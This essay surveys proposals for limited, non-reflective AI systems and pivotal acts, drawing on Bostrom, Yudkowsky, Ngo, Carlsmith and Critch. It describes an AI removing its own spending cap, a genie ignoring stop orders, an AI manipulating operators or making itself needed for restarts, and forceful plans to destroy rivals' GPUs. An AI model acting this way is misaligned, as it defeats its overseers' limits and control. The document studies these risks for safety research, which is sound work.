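# Non-reflective AI systems as short-run tools: pivotal acts and limited genies

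## What a limited, non-reflective AI system is

A limited, non-reflective AI system is a proposed kind of AI that would do one bounded job and then stop, with little or no reasoning about its own goals, thinking or design. For example, suppose a laboratory owns an AI far better at molecular biology than any human team. The staff give it the genome of a new virus, ask it to design a vaccine and let it work for an hour. When it returns a design, they switch it off and clear its memory. People do all the remaining work, which includes testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and deciding who gets the first doses.

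The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their makers intend. Alignment theorists have often worried about a very different kind of system, one that would act on its own and shape the long-term future. Its goals would have to be right and stay right indefinitely. The limited system is an attempt to avoid that requirement. Its advocates usually want it for a pivotal act, an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects.

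### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted hypothetical superintelligent systems into types, which he called castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world toward broad and possibly very long-range objectives. The vaccine designer is near the border between oracle and genie. It hands over a blueprint, as an oracle would, but it would be a genie if it controlled the laboratory's robots and had an order to produce the first batch.

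*Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, places the castes on two scales: how far the system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. A genie and a sovereign may both pursue goals with great skill, and they differ mostly in how much say people keep. One reader's everyday analogues included search engines for oracles, industrial robots for genies and automated trading systems for sovereigns. These analogies are loose because none of the machines has general intelligence.

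Bostrom thought the lines between oracles, genies and sovereigns were thin. A sovereign whose only goal was to obey the commands people would have given a genie would behave like a genie, and an oracle could answer a question by printing the source code for a genie. On his account, the three differ in the safety precautions they permit. Designers can box an oracle, which means confining it and restricting its contact with the world, and they can also give it modest ambitions, which Bostrom calls domesticity. A genie is harder to box but can still be domestic, while a sovereign can be neither boxed nor domestic.

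One of Bostrom's oracle designs comes close to the limited system. The oracle's goal is to answer a single question and then terminate immediately. To ask another question, its designers reset the machine and rerun the same program. Bostrom limited the goal to one question because he thought an oracle with the goal of answering all future questions accurately would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easy ones.

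Bostrom was less enthusiastic about genies. Ordering a genie to stop works only when the failure is benign. If carrying out the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will disregard the order. A genie also gives enormous power to whoever commands it, whereas designers could in principle build a sovereign that favours nobody. He called the genie a compromise between an oracle and a sovereign, and not necessarily a good one.

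### Task-directed AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been more hopeful about genies, though only by comparison. He calls them task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he wrote much of the alignment material on Arbital, an online reference site. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as an AGI intended to follow a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that the AGI can complete it with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign.

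1. The AI can consult its users before and during the job. This helps only where something ambiguous comes up and the AI recognises it as ambiguous.
2. The AI can have limited powers. A bounded job needs only so much ability, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the safe approach as never running a dangerous search at all, instead of running it and trying to make sure that the right answer comes back. The same article is frank about the obstacles. More power helps with almost any job, so designers would have to suppress the pull towards it in many parts of the system. And a general intelligence has no separate module for thinking about cars that engineers could leave strong while they weakened the module for planes.
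3. The job ends. The AI can finish it inside some limited region of space and time. For this to hold, the AI must not rank the outcome higher and higher as it puts in more effort.
4. The job may be easier to describe. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI, with all that it must not do to the patients along the way, is difficult, but it might be simpler than giving a complete account of everything that people value.

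Yudkowsky estimated that the total benefit was modest and might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In a discussion below the article with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, he thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies and keeping it doing so, and a sovereign would add perhaps one per cent. Neither figure comes from an experiment. He weighed the benefits against a moral hazard that lasts as long as people use the system, since whoever gives the orders faces temptation each time.

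The third reason is that a goal can easily look bounded without being so. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose he gives the broomstick a utility function $U$ (a numerical score for outcomes) that equals 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space, time and maximum score. But a broomstick that maximises expected utility can never be wholly certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. One more bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

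To repair this, the broomstick accepts any policy $\pi$ with $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \geq 0.95$ instead of looking for the best one, carries it out and does nothing further. Such an agent is a satisficer. The rule still permits flooding the workshop, which also fills the cauldron, and it places no limit on damage after 1 p.m. Every process inside the AI must also be bounded, because a subroutine that improved its memory use as far as possible would recreate the original problem inside the AI.

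Task AI differs from "tool AI", though readers confuse the two. *Tools versus agents* recounts that Holden Karnofsky used "tool" for an AI that works out which action would best serve some parameter and shows the result to a person, and "agent" for one that takes the action itself. A task AI may do either. It is limited in the size of the job it does, but it may act with considerable autonomy within that job.

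### Four senses of reflection

The other half of the proposal is that the system should not reflect, but "reflection" covers at least four abilities.

One is self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, could in principle change its own source code.

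Designing a successor is a separate ability. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates what it requires with the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good grounds to believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. An AI that designs a smarter AI is in the same position, because it must approve the design without knowing in detail what the new system will do. It can design the successor without changing its own code. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that AI systems could drive rapid improvement in AI by automating research and development, and that agents that transform themselves have no natural role in that process.

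Systems also differ in how much they know about themselves. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is an extreme case of ignorance. It sits outside its environment and has more computing power than anything in that environment, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic".

Finally, a system may examine its own values. An assistant trained to be both helpful and honest might notice that the two sometimes conflict, consider which matters more, and change its priorities.

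A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A compiler can translate its own source code into a faster compiler without representing that code as its own. People can revise their moral views over decades even though they cannot edit their own neurons. A chatbot may be able to name the company that trained it without having access to its own parameters. "Non-reflective" therefore means little until someone says which ability is missing. Self-modification, successor design and the examination of values are worrying because each can change the goals that the system or its successor pursues. Self-knowledge does not change goals, though a system could hardly edit itself on purpose without it.

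Deciding what to think about next is a related but milder activity. *Vingean reflection* counts an agent as reflecting when it considers whether another minute of thought would help. A theorem prover does something similar when it drops a hopeless line of attack, without considering its values. Designers would presumably want to keep that ability while preventing the system from examining its values.

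### Reflective stability

A property of a system is reflectively stable if the system would keep it when able to modify itself. Arbital's *Reflective stability* extends the test to successors, so the agent must also only be willing to build successors that think as it does in the relevant respect.

Suppose a purchasing agent's goal is to buy the best microscope it can for a laboratory. Its programmers have added a line of code that blocks any payment above $10,000, but the goal itself includes nothing about money. If the agent can edit its code, it can compare versions of itself with and without the cap, and the version without it buys a better microscope. Deleting the cap is therefore an improvement by the agent's own standard, which means the cap is not reflectively stable. The goal of buying a good microscope is reflectively stable, because a version of the agent with a different goal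 would do worse by the current one. If the programmers had written the spending limit into the goal, so that any overspending counted as a loss greater than any gain in quality, the agent would have no reason to remove the cap.

*Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives an example of a safety proof that depends on a limit. A designer proves that a search over programs cannot turn up a malicious one as long as the search loop runs exactly 100 times. If more repetitions give better results, an AI with access to its own code has a reason to raise the number, and the proof no longer applies once it does.

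The satisficing broomstick has the same weakness. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, since it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough too. So the satisficing rule, which made filling a cauldron a bounded task, is reflectively unstable. Scruples can be lost in the same way. A commenter on *Foom and doom 2* points out that an AI that prefers not to commit murder itself will not necessarily build its successor to have that preference.

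A reflectively stable AI is not necessarily good. For example, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is reflectively stable in that respect, because it would build only other AIs that care about paperclips. *Preference stability* argues that goal-directed agents have an incentive to protect their goals once they understand how their code affects the world, but that less advanced agents might not be able to tell which changes would preserve those goals.

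Unreflective alignment is good behaviour that nobody has designed to survive the system's examination of its own values. The purchasing agent is a rough parallel, since it stays within budget as long as it has no chance to reconsider the budget.

### Three horizons

"Short-run" could refer to any of three lengths of time. Run length is how long the system works before its operators stop it and clear its memory. The objective horizon is how far into the future the system tries to affect outcomes, and a system with a short objective horizon is myopic. The effect horizon is how long the consequences of the system's work last.

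The vaccine designer has a run length of one hour. Its effect horizon is decades, because the people the vaccine saves will go on living, and a vaccine without lasting effects would not be worth asking for. Its objective horizon depends on what the AI is trying to achieve during the hour. If it aims only at a design that passes a given set of checks when the hour ends, the objective horizon is an hour. If it aims at the fewest deaths over the next thirty years, the objective horizon is thirty years, even though the run still lasts an hour. It might then have a reason to make the design depend on later work that only it could do, so that the staff would have to start it again.

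The 1 p.m. deadline shortened the broomstick's objective horizon but not its effect horizon. Someone still has to judge how a finished job will affect the world afterwards, and in his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky assigned that judgment to humans. They choose short-term goals that they expect to lead to good long-term outcomes, and the genie carries out those goals without forecasting the far future. Christiano replied that a system that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical.

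### The central argument

With these terms fixed, the case for limited, non-reflective systems is short.

1. An AI that acts on the world over the long run stays safe only if its goals survive its own reflection.
2. Nobody knows how to build a powerful AI whose goals are good and also survive reflection.
3. A system that does one bounded job, and stops before reflection matters, may not need such goals.

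If all three hold, people might be able to build a useful limited system well before they could build a safe sovereign.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes step 1. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, which is a much weaker requirement than surviving every possible course of reflection.

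Step 2 is harder to deny if it is read as a claim about what people know. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano described the open problem as how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably pursue the same goal afterwards. Fallenstein and Soares studied one part of this in *Vingean Reflection*, namely how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. People disagree about how much avoiding this problem would help. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI ruin* that the techniques then available were not on course to produce a powerful AI that would even refrain from killing everyone. A limited system would have to meet at least that standard.

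Step 3 faces two objections, both of which imply that a system strong enough for the job would already reflect. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* considers an AI that cannot use goal-directed reasoning to choose its next thought, and predicts that it would work too poorly to matter: "Safe but useless, much like a rock." Other researchers suspect that training on long, difficult jobs would teach a system to examine its values whether or not its designers wanted that.

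## Choosing a task: pivotal acts

Suppose a limited AI designs vaccines perfectly and never harms anyone. Every other laboratory trying to build a powerful AI will still be trying. If one of them later builds a system with bad goals and enough ability to act on them, the vaccines will not protect anyone from it. People who want a limited AI to reduce this danger therefore have to choose its task before its design, because the task determines how much ability the system needs.

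In September 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated the problem on a chat server, and MIRI later published the transcript. Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a few groups have AGI for between three months and two years. After that too many groups have it, and one of them increases its AGI's capability to a level that destroys the world. One of the early groups must use its own AGI to prevent this before then. In *AGI ruin* he compared a merely harmless system to a sponge, which anyone can build but which doesn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

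### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". An existential catastrophe makes an equally lasting difference for the worse. "Pivotal" originally covered both, but alignment researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for the beneficial ones. By late 2021, they used "pivotal" only for events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability.

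The term "pivotal act" spread faster than its definition. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon dates the Arbital article to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, with discussion increasing rapidly after MIRI released its 2021 debates. Raemon suspects that most people learned the term from context, and complains that they now apply it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades.

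Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term "pivotal act", so he labelled it "guarded" to ask readers to keep to the narrow definition. In his example, a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher who wants a paper they know they can finish writes about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one small influence on growth among many, so the paper will do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Nobody can rank projects by calculating how much each improves the distant future, so Yudkowsky wants a category narrow enough to exclude such arguments.

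He illustrates the category with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and most of the other cards are lesser AI systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace appears. If a shuffled deck has $r$ red aces and $b$ black ones, the probability that the first ace is red is

$$\frac{r}{r+b}.$$

This fraction does not depend on the number of other cards or the speed of dealing, so a card that makes the dealing 1 per cent slower leaves it unchanged. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. One that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable, but Yudkowsky does not count it as pivotal.

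The deck analogy also explains Raemon's complaint, because slower dealing helps only if somebody uses the extra time to replace black aces with red ones. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly said that a real delay of six years would be enough if people also had a plan that was sure to produce a good outcome in that time. Without such a plan, the delay is only half of a pivotal act.

### A safe oracle with nothing useful to prove

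Suppose the owners of an oracle fear that anything it prints might manipulate the reader. They keep restricting its output until it may only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, using Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The oracle writes each proof in a formal language. A separate program checks the proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem has a proof. If the checking program is sound, the oracle has almost no way to influence anyone.

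Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows what to ask the oracle, since there is no known theorem whose provability would protect the world. The oracle might speed up the mathematics that alignment researchers use, but mathematics already has many other contributors, and the alignment problem would still be unsolved and the rival laboratories still at work. So although the oracle is safe, it is not pivotal. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI would make it a high research priority if someone thought of a use for it that put people on a direct path to winning.

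Yudkowsky made much the same offer in his debate with Ngo. A theorem prover might rely on memorised patterns of proof, with an outer program directing the search, roughly as in a chess engine. He thought this outer program might be powerful enough without being reflective. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. He said a fairly shallow prover would be a plausible way to save everyone in that world, but nobody has found a real task with this structure.

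### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's contrasting example is a genie that can build molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules). Its makers have prevented it from modelling human minds in any detail. The operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software at high speed, with as little error as possible. The genie has to work out how to do this without running test simulations of whole brains. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

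One calendar week gives each researcher 10,000 weeks of thinking time, or about 190 years. Together, the researchers do roughly 9,600 researcher-years of work in that week. A government could get the same amount of labour by hiring 9,600 people for a year, but they would have only that year to learn from each other's results. The uploads could spend a decade of thinking time on one idea, discover that it was wrong and start again after about nine hours of calendar time.

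Uploading the fifty researchers would not itself solve the alignment problem, and they might fail to solve it too. Yudkowsky still counts the upload as pivotal because it would give them almost unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. They would also be the only uploads in existence, whereas the proof oracle would join a large profession of human mathematicians.

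The figure of 190 years overstates how much some kinds of research would gain, because the uploads would think faster but run their experiments on computers at ordinary speed. If training a test model took a day, they would wait 27 subjective years for the result. The speed-up therefore helps most with theory and least with experiments on large AI systems. The researchers would also have to stay sane and cooperative for several lifetimes, and small errors in the simulation might change their characters. Scanning could also endanger everyone else. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the algorithms of the human cortex, which other people then use to build an AI with bad values.

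Uploading is an attractive job for a limited AI because of how it divides the labour. The genie builds one device and stops, while people do all the thinking about the consequences, which may last as long as civilisation does.

### Other candidates

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting every GPU, the type of chip used to train most large AI models. He does not recommend it. He uses it in the debate with Ngo to indicate how much power a pivotal act would need, and says the act he has in mind would be easier to align. *AGI ruin* calls melting the GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required.

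In his version, the AI designs nanomachines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs. To do this safely, it would have to anticipate a huge variety of environments, including hospitals and aircraft that depend on computers. The task has a clear end point, but it covers the whole planet, and the AI could never be certain that it had finished. The effects might also be brief. People would still know how to make GPUs, so factories could replace them unless the AI also destroyed the factories or kept watching for new GPUs. If it kept watching indefinitely, its task would no longer be bounded, and it would be close to being a sovereign.

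Enhancing human intelligence would require a deep understanding of genetics or the brain, but the AI could hand over a design and stop, as the vaccine designer did. Arbital counts this as pivotal only if the best enhanced people are qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest people alive now. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever does not qualify. Gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. The benefits would last for lifetimes but might arrive late. A treatment for embryos, for example, would take decades to produce its first researcher. Carlsmith has a similar worry that relying on enhanced human labour in general may require the world to hold back AI development for too long, though he regards brain emulation as the fast version.

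Automating alignment research needs the least exotic technology. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes aiming for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the researcher Jan Leike. He argues that building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore also build the research AI and then have fast, expert help with the rest, and if they could not build the superintelligence unaided, the research AI might still help them do it.

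A single experiment is a well-bounded task, but a research programme has no obvious end, and people have to judge its results. Carlsmith divides research by how hard that judgment is. The easiest work to judge is the kind where people only need to check whether a number went up. Normal science is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of doing so. Conceptual work is hardest, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and Carlsmith notes that philosophers and futurists have not often reached agreement this way. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve how people check the conceptual work.

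In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this general strategy could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, so honest research agents could assemble a convincing safety case for a misaligned system. A human team can also convince itself of a bad safety case, but people who rely on a large volume of machine-made research have less chance of noticing the error.

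The knowledge from such research would last, but people could still ignore it, and Carlsmith accepts that restraint in AI development would remain extremely important. Automation might even make the race worse, because the same generation of AI systems could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A commenter on LessWrong, replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, pointed out that developers can judge progress in capabilities by revenue, and later by the output of chips and electricity, while alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Developers can also recover from a failed capabilities project, but a failure of alignment may be permanent.

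Alignment research is also a difficult task to give a non-reflective system, because it requires reasoning about how AI systems acquire goals, how they might deceive people and how to design their successors. Many of the AI's conclusions will apply to itself, whereas an AI that designs nanomachines has no need to think about minds. Developers could forbid an AI that does alignment research to modify itself, but they could hardly keep it ignorant of how such systems work.

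### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky often uses a task with no value to show that a small task can require great power. The AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells but not molecules, on a plate and then stop without having caused any great harm. To do this, it would have to invent biological or molecular engineering well beyond anything people have, and Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs roughly that level of ability.

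The strawberry task involves only one plate, could be due within a week, and has an uncontroversial purpose. But whatever technology copies the strawberry's cells could presumably make other things, including a pathogen. So a task can be bounded in space, time and purpose and still require a dangerous machine. The task measures engineering ability, however, so it is a poor guide to acts that depend on other skills. An AI could be an excellent alignment researcher without knowing how to copy a strawberry.

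### The dispute over weak pivotal acts

The ideal task would be one that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous. *AGI ruin* claims that no such task exists.

1. A pivotal act must stop every other group from building an AI that destroys the world, including groups that do not want to be stopped.
2. Those groups are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If ordinary human effort were enough, someone could do it today without waiting for AI.
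3. The AI must therefore contribute something that people could not work out for themselves.
4. An AI capable of that is not passively safe, which means that weakness alone no longer prevents it from doing harm. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its safety features work.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is the most doubtful. Chess engines beat every human player, and AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do, yet neither is a threat to anyone. Yudkowsky grants this in his debate with Ngo. He said people might safely design nanofactories with AlphaFold 3, which did not yet exist, if that turned out to be the same kind of problem as predicting protein shapes. He doubted that it was, and described a nanoengineering AI with no general understanding of the world as one of the more plausible miracles.

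He expects the necessary skills to arrive together with dangerous ones, just as an AI trained to drive red cars well would also be able to drive blue ones. Using a skill sparingly does not help either, because a visitor to the sixteenth century who asked for a single mRNA vaccine would need almost the same science as one who asked for a hundred million. These comparisons illustrate his expectation but are weak evidence for it, because nobody knew in 2021 whether the skills for nanoengineering and for taking over the world were as closely related as those for driving red and blue cars.

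Ngo thought that understanding the world and pursuing goals in it were less closely related. Evolution shaped humans to compete for power and did very little to make them good at science, so an AI trained mainly on science might become far better than people at understanding the world while remaining much worse at pursuing goals in it. He saw GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, as a modest example, since it could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. He also suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never learned to keep a long project in mind.

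Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with these systems, though he did not say they were impossible. Ngo offered three answers. The AI could do alignment research. It could help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations so compelling that the world's leaders slowed AI development.

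Yudkowsky replied to the first that an alignment researcher would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems was safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output affects the world, whatever it is called. He dismissed the monitoring plan as politically unrealistic and added that the AI would do little of the work. He said that persuading world leaders would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

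Ngo's case is stronger on safety than on usefulness. He makes it plausible that an AI could be very good at science and still be a poor schemer. But he admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific, and at the end of the first conversation he said he should think more about which ones he would defend. Yudkowsky's reply on persuasion is also too hasty. A laboratory could frighten a government, without manipulating anyone, by showing it an experiment in which an AI deceives its operators. The experiment would persuade because it was true and other laboratories could repeat it.

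*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar proposal in its list of pivotal acts for predictive models, AI systems that only predict what would happen or what someone would write. The list includes producing alignment research, obtaining a "warning shot" about alignment, and helping with science that might lead to brain emulation or nanoscale manufacturing. It also discusses using a model to amplify persuasion, provided people first make sure the claims are true. Another suggestion is to make a lot of money from technological forecasts and spend it on safety research or on hiring researchers away from work on capabilities. This is the weakest entry by Arbital's standard, since Arbital gives making a billion dollars on the stock market as an example of a non-pivotal act. Brain emulation and nanotechnology would be pivotal, but a model that could predict how to build them would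 not obviously be weak. Yudkowsky made this objection to Ngo about text prediction in general, arguing that if the text contains deep, goal-directed reasoning, predicting it takes the full ability of an AGI.

Step 2 also has a gap, because people may fail at something for lack of time or workers rather than intelligence. Uploading fifty researchers would make them faster but no cleverer. Carlsmith's alignment MVP, at the level of a top human expert, would likewise have an advantage in speed rather than intelligence. Carlsmith expects any AI that could take control from humans to be capable of alignment research at that level, and infers that someone will probably have such an AI for at least some period before a loss of control. If so, a large amount of expert-level work might be enough. But an AI that matches the best human researchers and runs in thousands of copies is a good deal more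 dangerous than a system that is safe because it can do very little.

A commenter under Raemon's post questioned the demand for one decisive act. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding layers of protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to another. In terms of the deck, forty measures that each raised the share of red aces by two percentage points would do as much as one card that raised it from 10 to 90 per cent. Another commenter replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the history of other complex systems is a poor guide to it, and doubted that humanity would survive without some new technology that prevents AGI from spreading. The argument in *AGI ruin* leaves open whether a combination of weak acts might be enough even if no single one is. Supporters of a combination would have to show that it would end the danger and not merely postpone it.

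### How much time an act would buy

Even if an AI shut down every rival project, the group controlling it might still face pressure from within to act quickly. Some writers on alignment call this internal time pressure. Suppose five governments share control of the AI, and each fears that a rival party or a coup will soon deprive it of its share. All five would have a reason to settle the world's future quickly.

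In one thought experiment, a limited AI permanently shuts down all unauthorised AI projects and guarantees that any sovereign people launch will have exactly the goals they choose for it. Internal pressure then forces them to launch a sovereign soon. All but one of their many proposals would turn out well. The exception rescales everyone's preferences so that each person's have the same variance, adds them up and maximises the total. Nobody has noticed that this sovereign would build a successor that gently reduces both suffering and the size of the population. People would live pleasant lives and gradually lose interest in very long ones, and after a few dozen generations humanity would die out without anyone objecting. This will happen if the proposal's supporters win the political argument before someone spots the flaw.

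In this story the limited AI did everything its designers asked. The act was also a great improvement, because some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone soon. It therefore meets Arbital's definition, which requires a drastic increase in the probability of a win but no particular length of delay. But it left people too little time to examine their own proposals, so they would have needed to start that work before the act. The thought experiment assumes the internal pressure and gives little reason to expect it, but it does show that people can run out of time even without competitors. Uploading might not help either, since fifty people who live through 190 years in a week could fall out during those years.

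### A test for proposed tasks

Anyone who proposes a task for a limited AI should be able to answer these questions.

1. The AI has finished the job and is switched off. What stops the next laboratory from building a dangerous AI, and for how long?
2. If the answer is only a delay, what will people do with the time, and why should they finish before it runs out?
3. Would the result change the odds by itself, or would it be one contribution among thousands to something like economic growth or mathematics?
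4. Why can people not do the job already? If they lack a skill, would an AI with that skill be dangerous? If they lack time or workers, would many fast copies of an ordinary expert be enough?
5. Can the AI really stop when the job ends, or does the result depend on its standing guard?

In one version of Ngo's monitoring plan, the AI would design a tamper-proof sensor that shows inspectors what a data centre's chips are computing. This proposal does well on the last two questions, because the AI's job ends when it hands over the design, and designing a sensor probably requires much less dangerous knowledge than persuading presidents. It does worse on the first, because a sensor stops nobody unless governments agree to install it and act on its readings. If the main obstacle is getting governments to agree, a better sensor may change very little. The protection also lasts only as long as their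 agreement, and somebody still has to use that time to solve the alignment problem.

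## Deciding whether to attempt a pivotal act at all

A task may look pivotal and still be something nobody should attempt. Most acts that would stop every rival laboratory involve force or stealth, and a group has to plan them long before it has an AI that could carry them out. Some critics think this planning does harm even if the group never acts.

### The case for attempting one

Proponents argue that dangerous AI technology will spread quickly. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so an AGI project needs a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. Even if all the large companies hold back together, they only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Proponents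 conclude that someone must stop even the last and most careless developer, and they expect that only a group with its own AGI could.

Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That risk would be monstrous in any other branch of engineering, and it makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain extinction. The case for a pivotal act therefore depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive without one.

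A simple model shows how much. Let $r$ be the probability that humanity survives if nobody plans a unilateral act and people rely on governments and ordinary cooperation. A group that does plan one gets the chance to act with probability $a$, and humanity then survives with probability $s$. If the group never gets its chance, the plan may still have frightened its rivals into taking more risks, so the probability of survival is now $r'$, which is lower than $r$. Planning the act improves the odds only if

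$$a s + (1-a)\,r' > r.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.2, $s$ is 0.5 and the fear reduces $r$ by a fifth, so that $r' = 0.8r$. Planning the act then raises the probability of survival only if $r$ is below about 28 per cent. Someone who puts $r$ at 5 per cent would see the probability rise to about 13 per cent, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent would see it fall to 42 per cent. These two people could agree about the laboratory, the AI and the reaction of rivals, and still reach opposite decisions.

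### What the plan does to the planners

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known case against such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argues against the idea that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His examples of force include hacking into competitors' computers, releasing tiny robots that destroy chips, generating media campaigns to get competitors closed down, and threatening to do such things. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that some other project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets it, but he denies that the first group should therefore attack the others. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought it should.

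Most of Critch's objections concern the years before the act. The laboratory has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the staff grows, colleagues know each other less well, and a new recruit who doubts the plan starts to look like a possible traitor. In a sequel, Critch adds that a chief executive should find such employees unnerving, because someone who would break into a rival's data centre for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AGI.

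Employees also change jobs and talk. Once other companies learn of the plan, they have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they rush to build AGI first and take less care. If the original laboratory still gets there first, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them. That pressure would be especially bad for a limited AI, which depends on people who check its plans patiently and are willing to call off the job.

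John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems of a unilateral act without comparing them with those of the alternative. He argued that getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together might be much harder. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that have to come before it, which would alarm other laboratories long before anyone acted. Wentworth still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react to the intention.

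Wentworth is right that the post makes no such comparison, but his own estimate of a hundredfold difference is a strong claim. If a single group had a 10 per cent chance of success, governments would have only a 0.1 per cent chance. He gave no evidence in his reply that their chances were that low.

Critch also argues that a laboratory need not do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. The first commenter on his post objected that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Banning that research ought to be easier than regulating AI, since everyone understands plagues and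 no huge industry profits from the experiments. Another commenter wondered whether campaigners should try to ban gain-of-function research first, as practice. A clumsy campaign against AI could turn the industry hostile or make the issue partisan, whereas a failed campaign over pathogens would at least teach them which methods do not work.

### Pivotal processes

Critch thinks humanity should have a quick, non-nuclear way to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet. He objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it, not to large changes or even weapons that destroy computers.

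In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch prefers a pivotal process, carried out by many institutions, to a pivotal act by one. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each supplied a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. Critch accepts that coordination is difficult and does not predict success, but he considers a process safer, because it does not change the whole world at once, and more practical, because nobody has to fear that one laboratory is about to take drastic action alone.

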